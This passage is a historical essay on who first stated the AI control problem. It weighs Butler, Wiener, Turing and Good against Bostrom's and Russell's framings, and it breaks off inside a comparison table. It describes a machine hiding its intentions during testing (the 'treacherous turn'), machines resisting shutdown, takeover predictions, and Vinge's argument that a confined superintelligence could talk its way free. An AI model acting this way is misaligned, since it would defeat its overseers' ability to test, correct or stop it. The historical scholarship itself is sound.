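# Whether I. J. Good first articulated the AI control problem

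## The claim about Good and what counts as stating the control problem

The AI control problem is the problem of ensuring that machines more capable than people do what people intend, or can be stopped when they do not. It became an academic subject only in this century, but the worry behind it is much older, and more than one person has a claim to have stated it first.

The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009), who published as I. J. Good, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. It could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to runaway growth that Good called an "intelligence explosion". In a paragraph that Bostrom (2014)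 reprints in *Superintelligence*, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The case for Good as the first to state the control problem rests on that proviso. Bostrom suggests only that Good may have been the first to describe the intelligence explosion, which is a separate matter.

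Good has three main rivals. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world, and called for their destruction. Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, an online history of AI safety, credits Wiener with the first clear statement of the control problem and Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

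Good brought unusual experience to the subject. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he was the main statistician under Turing, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. He also worked with Colossus, the first large-scale digital computer, and MacTutor's online biography, *Irving John Good*, credits him with more than half the theory for its use. After the war he lectured in mathematics at the University of Manchester and worked on its early computer project. Archivists at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, say he worked with Turing both during and after the war.

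That acquaintance complicates the question of who came first. In a recollection that MacTutor quotes, Good wrote that he and Turing had discussed the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess at Bletchley. He didn't mention losing control of such machines there. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the two men developed their ideas independently, and an idea that one of them published may have begun in conversation with the other.

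### What the control problem is

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, popularized the phrase "control problem". He defines it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". By superintelligence he means an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, which for present purposes is the same as Good's ultraintelligent machine.

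The book opens with a simple example, a fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help with the nests. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough, and most fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind and try to work out the taming, but they have no owl to practise on and worry that the flock will be back before they have finished.

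Bostrom's formal version uses the principal–agent problem from economics. This problem arises whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act in its interest. Someone who pays for a superintelligence has this problem with the developers, and ordinary management methods such as background checks, independent auditors and close oversight help with it. The developers then have the same kind of problem with the machine, and Bostrom thinks the known techniques will not be enough to solve it. His text treats both problems as parts of the control problem, but his summary table reserves the term for the problem with the machine. The narrower usage is more appropriate for older writers, because employers worried about disloyal employees long before computers existed.

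The machine would be much harder to manage than an employee because people may not be able to rely on testing and correcting it. Engineers usually test a new technology on a small scale and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A machine that can plan strategically might behave well while people are testing it and change course once it is strong enough to resist them, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". People could then no longer replace the machine or alter its preferences, so the method of control has to be in place beforehand and work the first time.

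He sorts the possible methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from every network, surrounding it with metal mesh to block radio signals, and letting it answer only yes or no. Motivation selection shapes what the machine tries to do, such as by giving it rules or goals from the start.

A takeover prediction is easy to confuse with a statement of the control problem. It is a claim that machines will come to dominate people, with no account of how anyone might prevent it. Turing's remark about machines taking control is an example if read alone. Stuart Russell quotes the remark in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and later in the essay writes of "Turing's problem of control", as if the prediction had already posed a problem that someone might solve. Turing may deserve credit for stating the control problem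 because of other things he said, but not because of this remark.

The other neighbouring problem is goal specification, which means giving a machine the purpose its makers really want, as distinct from being able to stop it. Russell, a computer scientist, gives the example of the software that selects what people see on social media. Its makers typically tell it to maximise clicks, and he argues that over the long run it will learn to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. Nobody wanted that, so the makers have specified the goal badly. But the software is no cleverer than its makers, and they could switch it off. Conversely, people might lose all power to stop a machine whose purpose happened to suit them.

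The two problems become harder to separate as machines grow more capable. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend itself against interference that would keep it from that objective. A badly chosen goal that would be only a nuisance in a weak machine may therefore be impossible to correct in a strong one. (Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, which under certain assumptions removes its incentive to resist being switched off and may give it a reason to allow it.) Bostrom likewise treats the choice of goals as one family of solutions to the control problem. So a warning about purposes can count as a statement of the control problem, but only if the writer has in mind a machine that people cannot readily stop. Much of the case for Wiener depends on whether he had such a machine in mind.

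AI safety researchers now also use "AI control" in a narrower sense, for safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access that should prevent serious harm even if an AI system is trying to get round them.

### Five questions for each text

Asking the same five questions of every candidate is more useful than searching for the phrase "control problem", because no one writing in 1863 or 1951 used Bostrom's vocabulary.

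1. Does the writer say that machines will surpass people?
2. Does the writer say that people may lose control of them?
3. Does the writer treat the outcome as depending on what people do?
4. Does the writer explain why control is hard?
5. Does the writer propose a means of keeping control?

Bostrom's book meets all five criteria, so it is a convenient benchmark, though hardly a fair one for judging a newspaper letter or a single sentence.

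A fatalist can agree that machines will surpass people and that people will lose control of them. A takeover prediction meets both of these conditions but does not state a problem, because a problem is something that people might solve or fail to solve, and the prediction does not make clear that the outcome depends on what people do. Adding a single "unless" or "provided that" may be enough to meet this further condition.

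Explaining why control is hard takes more than raising the problem, since a writer can raise it and then dismiss it by assuming that an off switch would do. The explanation must give some reason why superior intelligence would defeat the obvious precautions. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk (lukeprog, 2012), includes a good example. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued against confining a superintelligent machine by comparing it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, Vinge wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that had the side effect of setting them free. The argument is open to doubt, but it identifies how confinement would fail and why intelligence would be the cause.

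The means of keeping control that a writer proposes need not be good. Banning all machines is a drastic remedy, but a writer who recommends it has plainly seen that people have a choice.

How many of these a text must satisfy depends partly on how we define "stating the control problem". By a loose standard, a writer has stated it by saying that machines will outdo people, that people may lose control, and that the result depends on what people do. A stricter standard also requires the writer to explain why the obvious precautions might fail, because otherwise the reader has no reason to think that taking precautions is difficult. Neither standard requires a solution. Mathematicians get credit for posing problems they cannot solve, and it seems right to treat writers on the control problem the same way.

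Very short texts need careful reading, because anyone who has read Bostrom can find much of his book in Good's eleven words about docility, and could do much the same with a sentence of Wiener's. Writers should get credit for what they asserted or argued, not for what a later reader can derive from it.

It is also possible that no one person was first on all five questions. lukeprog concluded from his timeline that the ideas grew gradually over decades rather than appearing all at once in a few great minds. That is a good reason not to expect a single name, but it still makes sense to ask who came first, because the steps in a gradual development have dates.

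### Which date counts

The order of the candidates depends on whether one dates an idea by when its author wrote it down, spoke about it in public or published it.

On 17 December 1958, Good gave a lecture to an IBM research laboratory at Yorktown, New York. IBM printed a paper based on it as an internal research report on 2 June 1959. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) ends with a passage on machines that design better machines and on the aim people should give them. Wiener's warning appeared in a journal in 1960, and Good's proviso followed in an edited volume in 1965. Wiener is therefore five years ahead of Good if only journals and books count, but Good is about a year ahead of Wiener's article if the IBM report is included.

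Even the lecture and the report can't be treated as the same source, because Good had more than five months to add to the text or reword it. The wording is securely dated only to June 1959, though the idea probably dates from December 1958.

Good gave talks on the subject of his 1965 paper in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft that April and amended it in May 1964. This is presumably why flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* has the earlier year in its title. Virginia Tech's catalogue entry for the paper has an issue date of 2005, when the university reissued it as a technical report, and 1965 appears only in a note.

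Turing made his remarks in 1951, but they were not published until after his death in 1954, so a strict publication rule would date them years later. Later writers also disagree about which text they are quoting. Russell attributes the sentence about machines taking control to a BBC radio talk, while lukeprog correctly attributes it to "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", from the same year.

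The most defensible rule is to credit a public statement from the day it first had an audience, and to give the publication date as well where the two differ. This rule covers lectures, broadcasts and printed reports. It excludes private conversations, including whatever Good and Turing said to each other at Bletchley, because no one can now check what was said. The drawback is that the rule can give priority to a remark that was made to one laboratory and influenced almost nobody. Good's lecture may well have come first without having much influence.

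### Fiction and satire

If fiction counts, none of the four men was first on every point. lukeprog's timeline includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy all but one of the human race, and Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947). Williamson's machines have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, which they carry out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists. The plot combines a failure of goal specification with a loss of control, and it appeared more than a decade before Good's lecture or Wiener's article. In the text that flyingpenguin reproduces, Good followed the proviso with the remark that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, which suggests he knew that science fiction writers had made it.

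Stories are still worth treating separately, because a story only depicts something happening. The reader has to supply the claim that it could happen in reality and that people should do something about it, and different readers will supply different claims. *R.U.R.* and *With Folded Hands* are good evidence that an idea was in circulation, but not that anyone had stated it as a problem.

Butler is the difficult case because he was a satirist and may not have meant what he wrote. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) groups his 1863 piece with *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, as expressions of an old fear that people's creations will turn on them. But Butler's piece is a letter to a newspaper, not a story. It argues for a recommendation, and we can ask the five questions of an argument whether or not its author was joking. Satire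 that makes an argument should therefore count, with a note that its author may not have been sincere. This decision matters because excluding Butler would move the earliest date among the four candidates from 1863 to the middle of the twentieth century.

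## Earlier warnings: Butler, Wiener and Turing, 1863 to 1951

### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed Cellarius. Butler was in his twenties and working in New Zealand, where he had read *The Origin of Species* soon after arriving in 1859, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). His letter treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that is evolving much faster than plants or animals.

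Butler reasoned that people were breeding their own successors. Engineers kept adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect has done for people. In time, people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. He expected machines to look after people as farmers look after cattle, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Unlike farmers, they would have no reason to eat what they kept. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce unaided, and Butler observed that machines were already helping to make machines.

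Butler declares in the letter that machine supremacy is merely a question of time, then in the next paragraph calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. These paragraphs contradict each other if taken literally, so the sensible reading is that supremacy is certain unless people change course. Butler also anticipates the reply that nobody could now give up machinery. If that is true, he says, it proves that our servitude has already begun.

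Butler does explain why control would be hard. Machines are useful, and more and more people spend their working lives tending and improving them, so nobody would want to stop the machines even though anyone could. This is a real difficulty, but it differs from the one Bostrom describes, in which a machine's own intelligence defeats the precautions. Butler's remedy is also crude, because he offers only a choice between abolishing machines and serving them, with no way to keep powerful machines and remain in charge of them. The letter therefore meets the looser standard for stating the control problem but not the stricter one.

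Butler developed the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller in an imaginary country. Three decades later, he recalled in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The traveller learns that the Erewhonians destroyed their advanced machinery some five hundred years earlier, after a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won using the best available weapons and several new ones they invented.

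The treatise that started the revolution, "The Book of the Machines", improves on the letter in an important way by addressing when people must act. Its fictional author fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and asks whether people should not have the process "checked while we can still check it". He wants to destroy the more advanced machines now, though he admits that they are harmless in themselves. So people have only a limited time to act, and they have to do so before the danger is visible. The treatise also explains more fully how people lose control. Taylor and Dorin pick out its claim that machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", with owners always willing to pay for a better model.

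Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in his *Preface to Second Edition* and professed the deepest admiration for Darwin. He described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. This description damages his claim more than a charge of joking would, because people often joke in earnest, but a writer who calls his own analogy specious has disowned the argument that rests on it.

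The disavowal concerns the novel and may not apply to the letter he wrote nine years earlier. But by 1865 Butler was already trying out a different position in a second letter to *The Press*, "Lucubratio Ebria", which treats machines as extensions of the human body that improve the species instead of competing with it. It seems right to credit him with publishing the argument in 1863 and to leave open whether he ever believed it.

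Plenty of stories supported Good's later aside about science fiction, and Taylor and Dorin describe several that anticipate parts of the problem. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the besieged humans' only remaining means of control is the secret formula the robots need to make more of themselves. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight off an alien invasion. That machine starts further rounds of improved designs, much like the intelligence explosion Good described 33 years later.

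### Wiener's essay and book

Norbert Wiener wrote about Čapek's play in a 1950 *Prologue* to it that the MIT archives list among his papers. By then he had already written his own warning about machines that might not obey, but almost nobody had read it.

In 1949 the *New York Times* invited Wiener to describe the coming machine age, but it did not publish excerpts from his essay until 2013. According to John Markoff, who introduced the excerpts, the Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for a second. The paper then wanted to combine the two and asked Wiener to resend the first. He was travelling in Mexico, thought it too much trouble to have someone fetch the draft from his office, and dropped the project. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar working on Karl Popper, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012.

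Much of Wiener's *The Machine Age* (1949) concerned work. He expected computing machines to take over human judgement at all but fairly high levels, and to run factories with almost no employees. Near the end he turned to two other, separate dangers. One was that machines will do what they are asked even when people should have asked for something else. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. This warning about goal specification came eleven years before the article for which Wiener is better known.

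The other danger came from machines that learn. Wiener argued that the more independence people give such a machine, the more they risk "possible defiance of our wishes". He compared it to a genie that will not willingly return to its bottle and has no particular reason to wish people well. This is much closer to the control problem. It also helps explain why control is hard, since learning from experience makes the machine both more useful and less predictable.

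Wiener thought the outcome depended on people, who could be humble and live well with machines or "be arrogant and die". He recommended humility but named no method of control. Nor did he say that machines would surpass people in general ability, since he left the highest judgements to humans. The essay shows what he thought in 1949, but it doesn't establish priority because it reached only a few newspaper editors.

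*The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a popular book on cybernetics, is stronger evidence for an early date. It again uses "The Monkey's Paw" and the genie, now to discuss two kinds of decision-making machine. Wiener writes that a machine that cannot learn will be completely literal-minded, so people must examine the laws of its action before letting it decide anything about their conduct. He adds that one that can learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they would accept.

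That wording comes from the second edition of 1954. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, says that it differs significantly from the first, although several chapters, which he doesn't name, are essentially unchanged. The passage, or something close to it, was probably already there in 1950, though the 1954 text can't prove it. The chapter discusses a newspaper review from December 1948, and Wiener marks some of the chapter's material as new since the first edition, which suggests that he was updating an existing chapter. The 1949 draft also has both stories. If the passage did appear in 1950, Wiener published a warning about disobedient learning machines before Turing gave either of his talks.

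In the same chapter, Wiener denied that a machine takeover was a present danger. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would govern whole populations. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to achieve "autonomous control over humanity", and that the real risk was that some people might use it to control others. But he said this weakness "saves us so far", so he did not rule out a takeover in the future. He also called Butler's remarks "incisive figures of speech" rather than science, arguing that nobody in Butler's day could have understood how automata behave.

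A few pages earlier, Wiener comes close to proposing a method of control. Discussing machines that learn to play chess, he distinguishes a preference, which a machine may come to override, from a constraint, which its designers fix permanently. If the rules of chess are not built in as constraints, a learning machine may turn without notice into one that does something else entirely. If they are, it may still learn tactics freely. Applied to the genie, this would have been a real proposal to let the machine learn only within limits it can't change. But Wiener uses the distinction only to explain chess machines, and when he reaches the genie, he urges people to keep responsibility for their own choices.

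### Turing's two talks

Turing discussed machines overtaking people in two radio talks, which later writers often run together. They say different things and need separate treatment.

The famous sentence comes from a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). According to a chapter summary headed *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester, where a panel debated each guest's presentation. Stuart Russell was therefore right to call it a radio talk. The programme was named after the year it began and ran for several years, so 1951 is the usual date for the talk and the earliest possible one, but it could have been later. *Philosophia Mathematica* published the full text in 1996 as a posthumous essay and marked it as a reprint, so it had presumably been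 printed before.

Most of the talk is about education. Turing proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and have a schoolmaster teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. If the machine seemed to be going wrong, a mechanic could return it to an earlier state and the lessons could be repeated. Turing also wanted a random element in the machine's choices, and noted that faking some of those choices would let someone steer its development to some extent. These methods all shape or correct a machine's behaviour, but Turing offered them as a way to make a machine intelligent and didn't suggest that they would keep an intelligent machine under control.

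In the final paragraph, Turing supposes that such machines are possible and considers what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them "to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*.

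So Turing makes a takeover prediction. He says that machines will surpass people and that people will lose control of them, and he explains why machines would improve so quickly. He attaches no condition to this outcome, proposes no precautions and gives no reason why they would fail. He mentions *Erewhon* only for the way machines take control, so the reference does not bring in the novel's revolution, in which people destroyed their machines in time.

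The date of the other talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", is more certain. According to Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, the BBC first broadcast it on 15 May 1951 in a series on automatic calculating machines. He quotes the talk from a 2004 edition.

Here Turing asks where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He says that even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compares this to the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humans, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He says the danger from machines is much closer and, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

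Turing names a means of control here, in a single clause, but not in the other talk. With "Even if we could", he allows that people might fail to keep machines subservient, and switching off the power is something they could choose to do. On a generous reading, that is enough for the looser standard. But he makes this concession only to argue that people would be humbled whether or not they kept control, so he doesn't need to ask whether a machine might resist being switched off, and he doesn't. Combining the two talks produces a much better statement of the problem, that machines will take control unless people can switch them off, but Turing doesn't say this in either talk.

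### Whether Turing meant a warning

Readers have disagreed about how seriously to take these remarks. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. Diane Proudfoot wrote in 2015 that Turing was gently mocking the fear of runaway machines, though with a serious edge. Gonçalves interprets the talks as satire of intellectuals, who valued their own cleverness above everything and stood to lose their privileged position once machines could match it. He thinks Copeland and Proudfoot both miss this target.

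His main evidence is that Turing had been making the same argument since 1947. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed objections to intelligent machines, including an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals. He said intellectual people had more to lose than others, and dismissed the objection as "purely emotional". In *Mind* in 1950 he called it the "heads in the sand" objection, which held that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that there can't be any. He explained that people would like to prove themselves necessarily superior because then they would be in no danger of losing their "commanding position". Turing thus raised in print in 1950 the possibility of people losing command, but as a fear that he was making fun of.

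Gonçalves argues that Turing sincerely believed in the machines and was not only joking. In his reading, Turing hoped they would spread power more widely, provided that individuals, rather than corporations or states, educated them. If this is right, Turing expected intelligent machines to unseat the people in charge and welcomed the prospect.

The interpretation fits the *'51 Society* talk very well. The talk's last paragraph begins with the religious intolerance of Galileo's day, then discusses intellectuals who fear for their jobs, and only then machines taking control. The May broadcast is harder to fit. In it, Turing twice calls the prospect a danger and says that it can certainly "give us anxiety", but he does not ask his listeners to do anything about it.

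Despite the irony, Turing still gets credit for the prediction and for mentioning the power switch, just as Butler does for his letter. But someone who warns of a danger normally wants people to avoid it, and neither talk gives much sign that Turing did. Russell writes of "Turing's problem of control", but Turing may not have regarded it as a problem.

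## Good's 1958 lecture and Wiener's 1960 article

Unlike Turing, Good and Wiener both wrote as though people should do something about the danger. Wiener's contribution is usually dated to 1960 and Good's to 1965, as in *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* also gives 1965 for Good. But in his IBM lecture of 17 December 1958, Good had already described the explosion and named the aim that people should give the machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was adapted from a lecture Wiener gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, a year and ten days after Good's.

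Good was also first into print. IBM issued his report on 2 June 1959, and *Science* published Wiener's article eleven months later, on 6 May 1960. Even the comparison least favourable to Good, between his printed report and Wiener's spoken lecture, puts Good nearly seven months ahead. Wiener comes first only if one leaves out Good's IBM lecture and report, or counts the warning about learning machines in Wiener's earlier popular book.

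Good and Wiener had at least spoken. In the lecture, Good says Wiener told him that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's well-known model of nerve cells was based on Wiener's own unpublished work. Neither text shows that the two men ever discussed how to control machines, but it would be rash to assume they worked independently.

### Good's closing passage

Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good was interested but unimpressed. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's main contributions. The last two paragraphs, about 175 words of a seventeen-page text, are about the future of the human race.

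Good leads up to them by guessing that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1988. His guess assumed that it would be developed within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

Good continues that once people have a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they can set it to work designing a better one. He says an "explosion" will then clearly occur. People will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody will need to work. The result may be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". Good devotes one sentence to a remedy, saying that the important thing will be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

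Taken alone, the remark about how the machines handle the problem would leave the outcome entirely to them. The sentence about aims gives people a part in it, which makes the passage more than a takeover prediction. But Good doesn't say how to give a machine such an aim, what would count as serving people, or what anyone could do about a machine with the wrong aim. He calls the task important but never suggests that it might be difficult.

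Earlier in the lecture, though, he had defined learning in terms of aims. An organisation with an aim learns when it uses experience to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. It can also learn at a higher level, by improving the way it modifies its procedures. Everything in this definition can change except the aim, so one could read the closing remark as a proposal to fix the aim, the one part of a self-improving machine that learning does not change. That would be an impressive idea for 1958, but Good did not make the connection, so he shouldn't get credit for it.

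The final paragraph gives Good's view that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". There would then be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that work on simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

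Good leaves out a step, presumably that programs for ordinary computers could become useful gradually, whereas an artificial brain would not. He says earlier that such programs had already had limited success. This is a strikingly early argument for favouring one line of research because its results would arrive gradually. An obvious objection is that Good expected the most efficient machines to combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks, so progress on the computer half might just as easily bring the explosion closer.

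The idea of an explosion had a precursor. In a December 1949 lecture quoted by lukeprog, the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size above which machines that build other machines can become "explosive", each producing successors more complex than itself. Good also uses the terms "critical size" and "explosive". He adds the possibility that people might not survive, and an instruction about what to do.

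Few people can have read the report, because IBM research reports circulated far less widely than *Science*, and a reader interested mainly in the perceptrons might not have reached page 17. Good seems to have remembered it. According to the text on flyingpenguin, his 1965 paper cites three earlier works at the words "intelligence explosion", and one of them is probably this report. The timeline by lukeprog credits Good, under 1959, with both the intelligence explosion and the need to give machines human-friendly goals. But it has no entry for Wiener's article, which makes Good look more alone than he was.

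### Wiener's argument

Wiener devoted a whole article to the subject. He began by disputing the belief that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He said that many people infer from this belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference, and so dismiss Butler's prediction. Wiener himself had treated Butler's remarks as figures of speech in his popular book. In the article, he argued that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while modern ones also did some thinking and communicating.

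Wiener's main evidence is the checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move on factors such as mobility and pieces gained or lost, gives every factor a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy in the endgame. He concludes that these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

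The checkers example supports the claim that someone can write the rule for adjusting a program's weights without knowing what the weights will be or what moves they will produce. "Control" is a strong word to use about losing at checkers, because the programmer could have stopped the game at any time. Wiener needs more than this example to show that learning machines are dangerous.

Wiener's argument is based on speed. He grants that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when their criticism is useless. The machine need not be more intelligent than people, only faster. Wiener compares this to a driver whose car has already hit a wall by the time the driver reacts. Learning makes the delay worse, because the designer no longer effectively understands how the machine reaches many of its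 conclusions.

Wiener applies this to the off switch. Turing had mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", without asking whether people would recognise those moments. Wiener argues that they might not. To prevent a disaster, people need both the power to change a machine's course and the information to know when to use it. Wiener compares people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because they get no information about their body's position. Similarly, people who can switch off a machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

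One of his illustrations is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This is a better example of goal specification than of a machine outrunning its owner, since the owner could have checked the warehouse for unsold bottles. The factory did exactly what the program required, but the program left out the need to sell the bottles.

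The war game is a stronger case because the mistake would be final. Wiener thought that people might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a push-button war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. It would have to learn from a game, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The purpose would therefore have to be right the first time. Bostrom later reached a similar conclusion by arguing that a clever machine might conceal its intentions during testing, whereas in Wiener's example the machine conceals nothing but people have no safe way to run the test.

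Wiener also compares the machine to a slave. People want a slave to be obedient and intelligent enough to help them, he writes, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. As machines operate at a higher level, he says, the dominance by machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

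This is the closest Wiener gets to a machine that defeats its owners by being cleverer than they are, but he does not explain how a machine would come to have wishes of its own, as the Greek slave did. Most of his other examples are about orders or wishes being carried out too literally. The sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns because an enchanted broom keeps fetching water as ordered, and the monkey's paw grants wishes to the letter. Wiener says that such tales assume magic to be literal-minded, but he includes the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him and is more hostile than literal-minded. In 1949 Wiener had distinguished the danger of machines that obey too literally from that of machines that defy people. In 1960 he does not separate them, although the bottle factory and the war game require only the first.

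### The wording of the famous sentence

Wiener states his conclusion in a sentence that later writers often quote, not always accurately. The version in *Science* concerns any machine that people "cannot efficiently interfere" with after starting it, because it acts in a way "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it finishes. He says that people who use such an agency had better be quite sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

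*The Virtuous Machine* (2018), a paper on machine ethics, reproduces the sentence correctly. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, leaves out "efficiently" and misspells Wiener's name. It also gives the page as 88, whereas the article is on pages 1355 to 1358 of *Science*, so the word may have been dropped in a reprint. The omission changes the meaning, because Wiener was worried about machines that people cannot stop well enough or soon enough, a much larger class than machines they cannot stop at all.

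Another common version is more misleading. It has "cannot interfere effectively", which is close enough in meaning, but replaces Wiener's explanation of why with an ellipsis. The omitted words summarize his argument about speed and information, and they are the part that bears most directly on control. Without them, the passage only warns readers to choose purposes carefully when using machines that are hard to interfere with. Anyone who knows only this version could fairly conclude that Wiener stated the problem of goal specification and merely assumed the rest of the control problem.

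Wiener advises people to choose the right purpose, and also to develop their understanding of their machines in step with the machines' performance. Near the end, he rejects the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. He doesn't explain how to keep understanding in step, and his own account of learning machines suggests that it would be very hard.

### Samuel's reply

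Newspapers covered Wiener's talk. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces one headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and another from 1960 in which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world. IBM had sponsored Good's lecture and printed his remark about extermination the year before, but there is no sign that it drew similar attention.

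Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He said that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

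This is a good answer to the comparison with a slave. If a machine has no will, it has no wishes to set against its owner's, and Wiener had not shown how it could acquire any. (The second half of Samuel's dilemma may not have troubled him much, because cybernetics studied people and machines as control systems of the same general kind.)

Samuel's reply is weak against the rest of the article. Wiener's bottle factory also has no will, and it ruins its owner by carrying out the programmer's instructions, just as Samuel says a machine must. "Put in" can also mean two things. Everything a checkers program does comes from its instructions and the games it has played, so in one sense Samuel had put it all in, or had at least written the rules for using it. But he had not foreseen everything the program would do, or it could hardly have beaten him. Wiener's argument depends only on this lack of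 foresight and on the machine being too fast for people to correct. Samuel comes close to conceding the lack of foresight when he allows for subsidiary intentions that the machine derives for itself, and the absence of a will has no bearing on the machine's speed.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and described his later concern with automation as "almost paranoid". Samuel was discussing a much calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener said that the danger came not from any independent will in the machine but from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which the machine embodied. Samuel approved of the calm, though he thought it rested partly on a failure to foresee how fast and complex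 computers would become. Yet Wiener had already described in 1952 a danger that requires no will in the machine, and the bottle factory is an example of it.

### Good and Wiener on the five questions

| Question | Good, 1958–59 | Wiener, 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Will machines surpass people? | Yes, once machines design better machines | At many tasks, but the brain will stay ahead at some level for a long time |
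| May people lose control? | By implication, since the machines might exterminate them | Yes |
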